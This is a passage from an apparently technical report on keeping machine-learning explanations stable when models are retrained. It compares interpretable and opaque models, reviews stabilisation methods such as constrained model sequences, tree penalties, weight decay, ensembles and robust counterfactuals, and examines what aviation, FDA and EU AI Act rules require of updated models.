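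Those small losses should be compared with the differences between models, which are equally small. For claim frequency on *pg15training*, the anchored EBM was as structurally stable as the GLM, its predictions changed half as much, and it kept four-fifths of its advantage in deviance. But for total cost on the Belgian data, the plain GLM was both more accurate and more stable than the anchored EBM. Because a random split contains no drift, the experiment couldn't measure the loss from anchoring a model to outdated predictions.

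The other method reuses the old model's hyperparameters. This cut the EBM's RMSS for Belgian claim frequency by about a third. It also cut the average change in XGBoost's predictions from 7.5% to 4.0% without reducing accuracy. Re-tuning had increased XGBoost's tree depth from three to five, so much of the original change came from the new settings. Elsewhere the gains were often small. Fixing the EBM's selected pairs as well reduced its RMSS for Belgian frequency by another 17%, but fixing the pairs while re-tuning everything else increased it by 14%.

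For some models, the search had already picked the same settings before and after the update, so holding them fixed should have changed nothing. The stability results still changed by up to 4.9%, probably because of random choices in training. With only one split and no repeated runs, differences of that size are weak evidence of a real difference in stability.

### What readable models cost on tabular data

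The best recent evidence comes from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets that ranks methods by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a method rated 400 points above another should beat it about 91% of the time. The paper also defines a method's "improvability" as how much lower the best method's error is, averaged over the datasets. The table gives four results from the November 2026 ranking in *TabAbax* (2026), whose developers were entering a different model.

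| Method | Readable | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (default settings) | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (tuned boosted trees) | No | 1,368 | 17.7% |
| EBM (tuned) | Yes | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Linear model (tuned) | Yes | 949 | 34.6% |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 70% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on nearly all. If every method had its average improvability on a dataset, the EBM's error would be about 4% higher than LightGBM's and 21% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. The linear model's error would be about 26% higher than LightGBM's.

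The accuracy gap has widened recently. In mid-2025, the leading entries in *TabArena* (2025) were neural networks and boosted trees fitted to each dataset. The leaders are now foundation models already trained on many other tables. Older claims that interpretable models sacrifice almost no accuracy were based on comparisons with weaker competitors.

Smaller or more selective comparisons have been more favourable to additive models. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Kruschel and others on 20 datasets, in which additive models were about as accurate as random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. The paper's own spline model ranked 11th of 29 methods on regression tasks and 7th of 32 on classification tasks, across 300 datasets.

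How much accuracy a readable model loses depends heavily on its type. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found EBMs the strongest overall, but it included no unreadable models, so it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for seven datasets using macro F1, a score that combines precision and recall for each class and is then averaged over the classes. XGBoost beat a decision tree by between 0.015 and 0.190, and logistic regression by between 0.015 and 0.616. Because the gap varies so much between datasets, an average is a poor guide to one hospital's records, and the developer has to measure the gap on those records.

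Developers therefore face a difficult trade-off between stability and accuracy. Linear models were usually the most stable in the insurance study, but they are also the most likely to lose a lot of accuracy. EBMs lose less accuracy, but their curves and selected pairs change more with retraining.

Some additive models are also hard to read in practice. The model that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested includes every pair of features, so a hospital using 50 features would have 1,225 surfaces to inspect. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the surfaces learned by EBMs are often too irregular to check against medical or other expert knowledge. Koike replaced them with simple bell-shaped surfaces and came close to the accuracy of more complex models on six datasets. Simpler surfaces might also be more stable because their shapes can vary less, but that needs testing.

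If the patient population changes, choosing an interpretable model may sacrifice less accuracy than an ordinary test set suggests. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed whole regions of the data from training, then tested their model and LightGBM on those regions. Their model's accuracy fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of 22 datasets. The average difference in *R*², the share of variation a model explains, was 0.247, but two datasets account for much of that, and the median was about 0.12. The researchers excluded 18 other datasets, mostly because both models failed on the missing regions or both did very well. The result is encouraging for smooth additive models, but the study tested accuracy on unfamiliar cases and did not retrain any model on a later batch of data.

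### Images and text

EBMs lose little accuracy on tabular data, but this doesn't carry over to images and text. In a table, "lactate" means the same thing for every patient, so one curve can describe its effect. But a pixel may show a lung in one X-ray and the background in the next, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep networks generally perform best where data are plentiful and that additive models remain competitive on tables, but gives no figure for the loss on images or text.

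On handwritten digits, Watson and colleagues' support vector machine made about ten times as many errors as ResNet18. A support vector machine isn't necessarily readable, so this rough comparison is better evidence about the accuracy lost with a simpler, more reproducible model than about readability. It is still a reason not to quote the EBM's 4% for a model that reads X-rays.

Developers can also use a network to detect recognisable findings, such as fluid in the lungs, and feed them into a short, readable equation. Retraining the network could change what it labels as fluid even if the equation stayed the same, so the developer would have to test both the findings and the equation for stability.

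### What to measure before claiming stability

A hospital that wants credit for an interpretable model's stability should first refit the model many times on resampled records from one period, choosing settings and features as it would in a real update. This shows how much the curves, splits or coefficients change when only the sample changes. The hospital should then refit the model on successive periods in their true order, which the insurance study couldn't do, and check whether they change more.

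For an additive model, the report should give the RMSS in total and for each feature, the change in the intercept, and the features or pairs that appear in only some versions. It should also mark the ranges with few patients. A curve that changes only above age 100 may matter little on most wards but could matter a great deal on a geriatric ward. For a tree, the report should give how often the first question changes and how many patients get a different sequence of questions. It should include changes in individual predictions alongside these results, because a model's structure can change even when its predictions are stable.

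The hospital should run the same refits on the best unreadable model it could have used, and report the accuracy of both models. It can use SHAP with one saved background set to compare their explanations. If the unreadable model's explanations are just as stable, the hospital may still prefer the readable one because physicians can check it directly, but it can't claim greater stability as a reason.

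## How stability can be built into retraining

A hospital that finds its model's explanations too unstable can change how it retrains the model, whether or not the model is interpretable. Sequential modelling, which Côté and Côté tested on insurance data, is one way to do this. Some methods stabilize the model, so that successive versions work more alike. Others stabilize only the explanation that users see, while the model can still change. A reviewer needs to know which kind the developer used, because a stable explanation can hide changes in the model.

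### Choosing a sequence of similar models

In ordinary retraining, a developer picks the most accurate model for the latest records and ignores the previous version. Bertsimas and colleagues choose a whole sequence of versions together. Suppose the records arrive in *B* batches, and *D*_b contains everything up to batch *b*. Let *L* be a model's loss (its prediction error) and *d* a measure of the distance between two models. Their method looks for the models that solve

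$$\min_{f_1,\dots,f_B}\ \sum_{b=1}^{B-1} d(f_b,f_{b+1})\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(f_b,D_b)\le(1+\alpha)\min_{f}L(f,D_b)\ \text{ for every } b$$

The accuracy tolerance α is the extra loss, relative to the best model for that batch, that the developer will accept for stability. The researchers chose this limit over minimising a weighted sum of loss and distance because hospitals have strict accuracy requirements and want to control directly how much accuracy they give up for stability.

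Searching every possible model is impractical, so the developer first trains a set of candidates for each batch on different random resamples and discards those outside the tolerance. Choosing one model per batch is then a shortest-path problem. Each remaining candidate is linked to every candidate in the next batch, and the length of each link is the distance between the two models. The shortest path from the first batch to the last is the most stable sequence. With 25 candidates in each of ten batches, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences, but the algorithm needs at most 5,625 distances.

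Suppose there are two batches, each with two candidate models. In batch 1, A1 has a loss of 0.100 and B1 has 0.101. In batch 2, A2 has a loss of 0.100 and B2 has 0.102. The distances are 0.9 from A1 to A2, 0.3 from A1 to B2, 0.7 from B1 to A2 and 0.1 from B1 to B2.

| Tolerance | Candidates allowed | Sequence chosen | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | A1, A2 | A1, A2 | 0.9 |
| 1% | A1, B1, A2 | B1, A2 | 0.7 |
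| 2% | A1, B1, A2, B2 | B1, B2 | 0.1 |

The second percentage point of tolerance adds three times as much stability as the first because it makes B2 eligible. Stability increases in jumps because there are so few candidates.

The last two rows assume that the hospital can still choose its first model. If A1 is already in use, staff will see a change of 0.9 at a tolerance of 1% and 0.3 at 2%. This matters because Bertsimas and colleagues recompute the entire sequence when a new batch arrives and deploy only its last model. They prove that if the old and new sequences start from the same model, the distance between the two deployed models can't exceed the combined length of both sequences.

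The proof relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. But the paper's distance for regressions is squared, and squared distances can break this rule. Moving a coefficient from 0 to 1 and then to 2 gives a total distance of 1 + 1 = 2, while moving it directly gives 4. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover that measure as it stands. More reassuringly, in a test with boosted trees, the distance between successive deployed versions was smaller than under ordinary retraining in eight of ten updates, and about 12% smaller on average.

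This method steadies the model, in whatever respect the chosen distance measures.

### Does 2% buy 30%?

Bertsimas and colleagues tried the method on the Connecticut mortality data, school yearbook photographs and news headlines, using logistic regression, decision trees, boosted trees and neural networks. They report that a 2% reduction in predictive power improves stability by 30% on average. These are the averages over the 12 combinations of dataset and model:

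| Tolerance | Improvement in stability | Loss of predictive power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.4% | 0.43% |
| 2% | 26.7% | 0.16% |
| 5% | 30.3% | 0.64% |
| 10% | 31.2% | 1.93% |

The headline result matches the last row, where the tolerance is 10%, but a 5% tolerance gave almost the same stability with a third of the loss in predictive power. Most of the difference in loss comes from the neural network on hospital data, which lost 15% of its predictive power at the 10% tolerance. Without it, the average loss in that row would be about 0.7% and the average improvement about 26%, so the typical loss was smaller than the headline suggests.

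The tolerance doesn't cap the loss once a model is in use. That network lost 15% under a limit of 10%, and three of the other 47 results exceeded their limits by smaller amounts, although the paper describes the actual loss as always well below the tolerance. The method applies the limit to validation records from the period after each batch, whereas the table reports losses on a later test set. A hospital should treat the tolerance as a target and measure the loss separately.

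The drop in performance that a tolerance permits also depends on the performance measure. The formula applies the tolerance to the loss, but in the hospital experiment the researchers applied it to the AUC. A 1% tolerance on an AUC of 0.90 permits a fall of 0.009, and a 10% tolerance would let it fall to 0.81. If the loss were the shortfall from a perfect AUC, a 1% tolerance would permit a fall of only 0.001.

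The individual results for the hospital are more useful than the averages. At a tolerance of 2%, boosted trees, which the hospital uses in production, became 25% more stable and lost 0.03% of their predictive power. Logistic regression became 61% more stable and lost 0.70%. The distance for logistic regression is squared, so the 61% corresponds to a reduction of about 37% in ordinary distance if every step shrank by the same proportion.

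How much stability a developer can gain probably depends on how much of the change between models was arbitrary. The researchers also simulated linear regressions whose true coefficients differed between batches. In those simulations, even tolerances of up to 30% improved stability by only 2% to 12%. They saw no obvious shift over time in the hospital data, which left more arbitrary change to remove.

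Retraining more often can also make each change smaller. On the hospital data, versions three months apart differed by roughly 0.21 to 0.28, compared with 0.30 to 0.37 for longer intervals. But a hospital that retrains quarterly changes its model twice as often as one that retrains every six months, so its staff could still see more change over a year.

### What the distance leaves out

For boosted trees, Bertsimas and colleagues measured distance by "gain", an importance score that adds up how much each feature's splits improve the fit. They then checked whether the hospital model's SHAP values had become steadier too. The average change between successive versions fell by only about 6%, from 0.086 to 0.081, and the largest change fell from 0.625 to 0.606.

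The same kind of model had become 23% to 25% more stable when measured by gain. Part of the difference is because the paper squares the distance between importance scores, but taking the square root would still leave an improvement of about 12%, twice that for SHAP. The researchers take the result as confirmation that the stability carries over to SHAP, but it carries over only weakly.

A hospital that shows its staff SHAP rankings should therefore use SHAP in the distance. The method allows this, though it requires computing SHAP values for every candidate. The hospital should also check the result with explanation methods that work differently, as Elangovan and Ting recommend.

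For neural networks, the paper proposes a distance based on singular values, which describe how strongly each layer's weight matrix stretches its inputs. They don't record which inputs it stretches. Suppose two networks take age and lactate as inputs, both in standard deviations, and have these first layers:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

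Both matrices have singular values of 2 and 1. If each network adds the two outputs, the first gives a score of twice the age plus the lactate, and the second gives the age plus twice the lactate. The most important feature has changed from age to lactate, but the distance is zero.

The opposite error is also possible, because the singular values can change while every prediction and attribution stays the same. This would happen if a developer took a network with the usual ReLU units, which pass on positive values and block negative ones, then doubled the weights and biases of one layer and halved the weights of the next.

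The problem seems to arise in experiments as well as in theory. The researchers repeated their earlier synthetic-data experiment with neural networks instead of logistic regression. Between networks with entirely different features, the singular-value distance was only a third larger than between networks with the same features (1.39 against 1.05), but the distance between feature importances was nearly five times as large (0.300 against 0.062). For logistic regression, both distances grew about sixfold. If the main neural-network results rest on singular values, as the paper's definitions imply, the 84% improvement on hospital data is weak evidence that the network's explanations became more stable.

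### Penalising a change of reasons

Developers can also build the old explanations into training. Suzuki (2026), in *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm*, does this for decision trees, where the explanation of a prediction is the path that leads to it, such as "lactate above 2 and age above 70". With *T*₁ as the old tree and *T*₂ as the new one, the method tries to minimise

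$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\bigl(T_2(x),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\delta(T_1,T_2,x)$$

The first term is the prediction error on the new dataset *D*. In the second, δ measures how much a patient's path has changed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The set *S* contains only the patients whom the old tree classified correctly, so there is no penalty for changing the paths of patients it misclassified.

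The penalty can change which feature the tree splits on when two features have close scores. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, two more deaths among those with low oxygen saturation were enough to make oxygen saturation the first split instead of lactate, by 0.021 to 0.020. Suppose there are five features, and the old tree split all patients on lactate and none on oxygen saturation. In the simplest version of δ, a split gets a bonus of 1/5 for a patient whose old path used that feature and a penalty of 1/5 for a patient whose old path didn't. With λ at 0.005, lactate's score rises to 0.021 and oxygen saturation's falls to 0.020, so lactate stays first. If oxygen saturation had become a much better split, it would have replaced lactate despite the penalty.

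Suzuki tested the method on ten datasets with 100 random splits, training the old tree on 500 records and the new one on those plus 500 more. With a small λ, the new trees were about as accurate as ordinary ones and their paths changed less. A larger λ made the paths even more stable but lost more of the accuracy gained from the extra records. Penalties based on how far the thresholds moved worked better overall than penalties that only counted features, and preserved more of the old tree's correct predictions.

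The method stabilizes the model itself, because a tree's paths are its structure. However, the main tests used random splits of the data. Suzuki notes that if the data drifted, someone would have to decide which patients' explanations should stay the same. Nobody has yet tested whether users benefit from the more stable trees.

For models that people cannot interpret, Suzuki describes an earlier method by Matsuno and others that penalises changes in SHAP-based explanations. It was first applied to models such as neural networks, and later work extended it to boosted trees. The penalty also changes the model, but it directly stabilises only the attribution. By the theorem of Black and colleagues, a network could take its labels from a new rule and keep the old network's gradients almost everywhere. A penalty on gradients could therefore preserve the explanation while the basis for the decisions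 changed. A SHAP penalty is harder to satisfy in this way, but a developer who trains on one attribution method should still test with another.

The "stability penalty" in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (2025) penalises differences between the SHAP values of similar inputs within one model, so it does not directly protect against changes in its explanations when the model is retrained.

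### Smoother networks and smaller weights

Some ordinary training choices make a network's explanations more stable without using the old explanations. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) studies two of them, weight decay and reduced curvature. Weight decay adds a penalty of γ times the sum of the squared weights, as ridge regression does. Curvature is how sharply a network's slope changes. A developer can lower it by replacing ReLU, which has a corner at zero, with softplus, a rounded version of the same function. A smaller value of the softplus setting β gives a gentler curve.

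Their theory has two steps. First, they limit how far the weights θ can move when the data change from *D*₁ to *D*₂:

$$\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{L}\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}}+C$$

Here *d* is the distance between the two datasets after matching each old record with a new one, 𝓛 measures how sensitive the old model is to its inputs, and *C* is a term they expect to be small. Multiplying γ by four halves the main term. Second, they limit how much the gradient changes for each unit of movement in the weights. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, that factor is at most

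$$\lVert\theta\rVert+\beta\,\varphi(\theta)$$

averaged over the weights between the old and new models, where φ is another measure of the size of the weights. The change in the gradient can't exceed the product of the two limits, so larger weight decay and lower curvature should both make explanations steadier. The formulas give only an upper limit, and Meyer and colleagues use them to predict the direction of an effect, not its size.

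They then trained networks on World Health Organization data to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the median. The old network saw records from before 2012 and the new one saw all years. After a full refit, the gradients had changed by these amounts:

| Unit | Weight decay | Average change in gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0.295 |
| ReLU | 0.001 | 0.150 |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 0.003 |
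| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.001 | 0.102 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.001 | 0.076 |

Test accuracy barely differed. In the corresponding fine-tuning experiments it ranged from 91.8% to 93.2%, with the smoothest network lowest.

Weight decay tends to shrink gradients, so the fall from 0.150 to 0.003 may overstate the gain in stability. If every gradient became ten times smaller, the changes would too, even if the features swapped ranks as often as before. Results for short lists of top features are therefore more informative. On a loan dataset, stronger weight decay and lower curvature also increased the share of the top five features that stayed in the top five with the same sign.

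Meyer and colleagues added slight noise to the loan training records and refitted a ReLU network with weight decay of 0.001. SHAP's top three features and their signs stayed the same after refitting for only 19% of the applicants tested, though some of the changes may come from the sampling in SHAP. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input, kept the same top three and signs for 90%. Both methods explained the same networks, so SmoothGrad made the explanations more stable but not the networks themselves. Averaging over a wider neighbourhood could make the explanations even more stable, but also less specific to the applicant.

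The researchers started every full refit from the old network's initial weights because earlier work by Black and colleagues had shown that a new random start changes the attributions. The theory similarly assumes that training on a given dataset always reaches a single best solution, which excludes the Rashomon effect. The findings therefore concern new data and don't show that weight decay or softplus protects explanations from a new seed.

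A hospital can use this limit by saving the initial weights and reusing them at each retraining. This makes the model more stable without obviously reducing its accuracy, but, like any fixed seed, it hides how much of the explanation depends on an arbitrary choice.

Fine-tuning starts from the old model's final weights. On the life-expectancy data, with ReLU and weight decay of 0.001, the weights moved by 1.53 with fine-tuning, compared with 3.50 with a full refit. The change in the gradients fell much less, from 0.150 to 0.122, so similar weights are not a reliable sign of similar explanations.

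*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives a similar result for small input changes to a fixed model, where curvature and the size of the weights also control how much the attribution changes. A smoother network may therefore give more stable explanations under both retraining and small input changes, which makes it easy to mistake a test of one kind of stability for a test of the other.

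### Averaging many models

When the seed changes an explanation, a developer can train networks with many seeds and average their attributions. If the attribution to lactate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.04, the average over 20 independently trained networks has a standard deviation of 0.04/√20, or about 0.009.

Black and colleagues combine this with a vote. Each network in a "selective ensemble" picks a label, and a statistical test checks whether the leading label is far enough ahead of the runner-up. If it isn't, the ensemble abstains. At their significance level of 0.05, an ensemble of ten choosing between two labels needs at least nine votes for one of them. An ensemble of five always abstains at that level, because even a unanimous vote gives a p-value of 0.0625.

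In experiments on seven datasets, any two ensembles of ten or more networks gave a test case the same label unless one of them abstained. Among single networks, at least two disagreed on up to 57% of the cases in a dataset. Ensembles of 20 abstained on 16.5% of the German credit cases and on 1.4% to 3.6% of cases in the other datasets. A hospital would need a procedure for the patients on whom its model abstains.

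The attributions also became more stable. On the German credit data, where the small overlap between single networks was noted earlier, their explanations shared 27% of the top five features. That is hardly more than the 20% shared by one network's explanations of two different applicants. Black and colleagues averaged the ensemble members' attributions for the winning label, which roughly doubled the agreement between explanations on average across the main measures. Agreement kept rising as the ensemble grew to 20 networks. Abstaining helped further where the single networks disagreed most.

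Averaging an ensemble reduces only the variation that differs between its members. If all 20 networks learn from the same new batch of patients, a chance pattern in that batch affects them all. If the seed contributes a standard deviation of 0.04 to an attribution and the data contributes 0.03, a single network's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.05. An ensemble of 20 lowers this to about 0.031, and adding more members can't bring it below 0.03.

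An ensemble makes the model more stable only if the hospital uses the ensemble to make predictions. If the hospital deploys one network but shows staff the average attributions of 20, only the reported explanation becomes more stable, and it doesn't describe the network in use.

The main drawback of combining models is that the result is usually harder to read. A physician can follow one short decision tree but not the combined vote of 20. Additive models are an exception, because averaging 20 of them gives another additive model, whose curves are the averages of the originals. The averaged model may be longer, however. If each original uses five of 30 features, the average could use all 30.

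An average explanation can also describe reasoning that no network in the ensemble uses. If half the networks rely on lactate and half on oxygen saturation, the average gives each feature half the credit. This describes the ensemble accurately, but it isn't evidence that both features matter for patients.

### Counterfactuals built to survive retraining

When a system gives advice such as "your application would succeed with less debt", a developer can choose suggestions that are likely to still work after the model is retrained. The simplest way is to recommend more than the minimum change, so that the person ends up well past the decision boundary. Such methods stabilize only the reported explanation and don't limit how the model itself changes.

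More elaborate methods estimate how the model might change. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) requires the altered input to get a prediction that is both confident and low in variance. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a generator that learns from an ensemble of plausible models, and the user sets the minimum average probability that the ensemble must give the desired result. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes other methods that offer a set or a region of suggestions instead of a single one.

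Until recently, researchers usually tested each method against changes they chose themselves, so the methods' success rates were not comparable. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, ran the same test on six such methods and two ordinary ones. They trained five neural networks on each of four tabular datasets. For each network, they made 200 altered versions, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, including new starting weights, resampled data, added data and a different architecture. They then counted how many counterfactuals still worked.

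The results depended heavily on the kind of change. One method, APΔS, comes with a probabilistic guarantee that covers small random changes to the network's weights but not retraining. On breast-cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after such weight changes, but only 11% did after retraining from new starting weights. Small weight changes altered only 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, while refitting on resampled data altered 4.9%. A robustness certificate is therefore of little use to a hospital unless it covers the kind of update the hospital makes.

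RobX was the most reliable method. It checks whether the current model's prediction stays stable under small random variations of the counterfactual, and if not, moves the counterfactual towards a training example that passes the check. For every dataset and kind of change, at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals remained valid. The rate for BetaRCE, which tests counterfactuals against a sample of retrained models, stayed above 91%.

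People have to make larger changes to get this reliability. APΔS always gave the smallest changes, and the stricter version of RobX always gave the largest. On home-equity loan data, the two versions of RobX were equally robust, but the stricter one raised the average change per feature from 0.96 to 1.37 (in units of each feature's typical spread). A developer should therefore look for the mildest setting that survives the expected updates.

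A larger change is also a less exact explanation. Telling an applicant to halve her debt may be safe advice, but if cutting it by a tenth would have been enough, the advice exaggerates how much she had to reduce it to get the loan. And a high survival rate is no evidence that the model's reasons are stable, because a suggestion can be so far inside the desired group that it works under two models that rely on entirely different features.

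## What certification regimes ask of a retrained model

Keeping explanations stable takes extra computing and sometimes reduces accuracy, so developers will want to know whether regulators require it. Three regimes cover most of the examples so far. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning in aviation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software, and has guidance on updating AI models. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI in many sectors, including medicine and lending.

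All three regimes set requirements for changed models, but a developer could meet them without comparing a model's old explanations with its new ones.

| Requirement | EASA guidance | FDA guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed and repeatable build | Version control of data and tools | A documented retraining method | Technical documentation, but no exact rebuild |
| Stable performance | Tests of the training procedure and of the model | Acceptance tests for each update | Consistent accuracy and robustness |
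| An explanation for users | Yes, suited to their task | Information in the labelling | Output that users can interpret |
| Explanations that persist across versions | No | No | No |

### Aviation

The objectives described here come from the second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and intends it as a basis for formal rules.

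Those rules are still proposals. In November 2025 EASA published a notice, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026, but EASA's overview for a September conference (EASA, 2026) lists only the first. A proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with no human present, came out in June and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The final wording may therefore differ from the 2024 objectives.

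A joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, which both write aviation standards, has been drafting an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that is meant to supply more of the detail. EASA described the standard as "under work" in March 2024, and its September 2026 overview does not mention it. An applicant who wants to rely on the standard should check that the final version has been published and that EASA accepts it as a way to comply.

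One of EASA's examples is a model that predicts how fast aircraft will climb or descend, to help air traffic controllers. Suppose its developer wants to retrain it. EASA's configuration-management objective covers versioning, change control and reproducibility, but the only items it lists for control are the datasets and the tools that transform the data. To rebuild a neural network exactly, the developer would also have to record the random seed, the training software and the hardware.

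Under a separate objective, EASA asks for "evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process", but uses "reproducibility" in a different sense. It suggests resampling the data to estimate variance, which is how much the fitted model changes when the training sample changes. A developer who only fixed the random seed could rebuild the model exactly but would not have this estimate. Under the same objective, EASA lets an applicant choose a simpler model with somewhat higher error if it still meets its performance targets, partly because simpler models are easier to explain.

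The objective closest to a retraining test reads: "The applicant should provide an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms." EASA lists replaced data points, added noise, labelling errors, random initialisation, optimisation methods and hyperparameter tuning as possible sources of instability. Nearly all of these can also change an explanation, but the objective does not specify what has to stay stable. The developer could train the climb-rate model 20 times, show that its predictions barely change and stop there, even if half the versions relied mainly on the aircraft's weight and the other half on the air temperature. Comparing the explanations would take little extra work once the 20 models were trained.

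The next objective in the list also uses the word "stability", but there it means robustness to small input changes, such as sensor noise.

EASA treats explanations as evidence, so there is a case for checking them again after an update. It separates the explanations that pilots and controllers need during operations from those that engineers, certifiers and investigators need. The second kind should help reveal remaining bias and show that the model has no unintended behaviour. Engineers who approved the old climb-rate model's explanations have approved only that version, like the physicians who examined the mortality model's ranking. EASA asks the applicant to choose and document explanation methods, but sets no limit on how much the results may change between versions.

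The concept paper discusses four changes to an approved model: a new location, a new function, new development software and new hardware to run it on. These do not include scheduled retraining on newer data from the same operation. The nearest case is transfer learning, in which a developer fine-tunes an existing model for a new or adapted task. All the training objectives then apply again, including the one on the stability of the learning algorithm. But for explainability, EASA lets the applicant take credit for work on the original model, "complemented to account for the learned ML model".

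That credit is generous, because in Meyer and colleagues' life-expectancy experiment, fine-tuning changed a network's gradients almost as much as a full refit did. An applicant who wants to reuse the original explanations should therefore show that they still hold, although EASA does not ask for this.

Retraining complicates two other EASA expectations. EASA warns that reworking a model after testing can invalidate the test set, so a developer who adjusts an update until its explanations match the previous version's may need fresh test data. EASA also wants systems to record enough data to explain their behaviour after an accident. Investigators would need the version running at the time, because a later version could produce a different explanation for the same output.

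### Medical devices

In the United States, a significant change to an authorised medical device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In 2022 Congress exempted changes "consistent with a predetermined change control plan", and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. The developer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together.

A plan has three parts. For a commercial version of the mortality model, the first would describe the intended changes, such as a refit every six months on new records with the same input features. The second would explain how the developer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and would state the results an update must reach. The third would assess the benefits and risks of the changes. The plan covers only updates that reach the required results, and the developer can release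 those without another submission.

The guidance focuses mainly on performance. Under the guidance, the developer should also explain how users will learn about an update, so nurses might receive a notice that the model has changed, along with its new accuracy. The developer does not have to show that the main risk factors are still the ones physicians examined.

A developer can still voluntarily add a check on explanation stability to its plan for updating the model. The plan might limit how far the SHAP ranking may change, measured with a saved background set, and require a panel of physicians to review any larger change before release. Once the FDA authorised the plan, the developer could not skip the check and still claim to be following the plan. This is probably the easiest way to make explanation stability a binding requirement under current US rules, though only for one device at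 a time.

Explanations can also affect whether software counts as a medical device. US law exempts some software that advises doctors if, among other conditions, the doctors can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. Each version would need to meet that condition, but successive versions could do so while giving entirely different reasons.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15, the AI Act's main performance provision, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This consistency requirement does not cover explanations.

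Explanations come under Article 13, which requires a system to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as the hospital. If nurses can interpret both the old mortality model and the new one, both comply, even if one emphasises lactate and the other earlier admissions. The provider would have to correct the instructions for use if they named the old risk factors.

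After a "substantial modification", the Act requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. Retraining that the provider described in advance can therefore avoid a new assessment, much as it can under an FDA plan. Even unplanned retraining requires one only if it affects compliance or purpose, so a change in the order of a model's risk factors would not usually require one.

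Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them, including "the main elements of the decision taken". Suppose a bank refuses a loan in June, retrains its model in July and receives the applicant's request in August. An explanation from the July model could list reasons that had no part in the refusal. To answer properly, the bank must have kept the June model or a record of its explanation. With either one, the bank could comply even if its explanations changed completely every month.

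The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act applies to aviation indirectly, through changes to aviation law, so EASA is writing its own specifications.

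### Would performance tests reveal a change of reasons?

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that a model can have bad reasons for its predictions and never fail a performance test, so a regulator cannot always rely on such tests instead of checking explanations separately. They propose certifying explanations as well as predictions.

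Their theorem uses a feature that never varies in the test data. Suppose the mortality model has an input *v* that is 1 if the patient's oxygen reading came from a new type of sensor and 0 otherwise, and the hospital has not bought any of these sensors yet. Let *s(x)* be the old model's score. The new model's score is

$$s'(x)=s(x)+W\,v(x)$$

where *W* is a large weight. Because *v* is 0 in every test record, the two models give every patient the same score. Their accuracy, AUC and calibration are identical, and so is any other statistic based on those records. When the hospital installs the new sensors, the second model's scores jump by *W*.

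Shakhovska and colleagues checked this on a synthetic problem with a weight of 8. The largest difference between the two models' predictions was zero, but once the dormant feature became active, accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41. Performance tests remain nearly blind if the feature varies a little. With a standard deviation of up to 0.1, the two models' coverage differed by less than 0.005. (Coverage is how often a set of candidate labels, built to contain the right one 90% of the time, actually does.)

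The theorem extends the one by Black and colleagues, which guaranteed only matching labels, by guaranteeing matching scores too. However, these two models differ only in how they would treat patients unlike any in the test records.

To detect the difference, Shakhovska and colleagues compare the models' internal weights. Their measure is

$$S=1-\cos(\varphi,\varphi^0)$$

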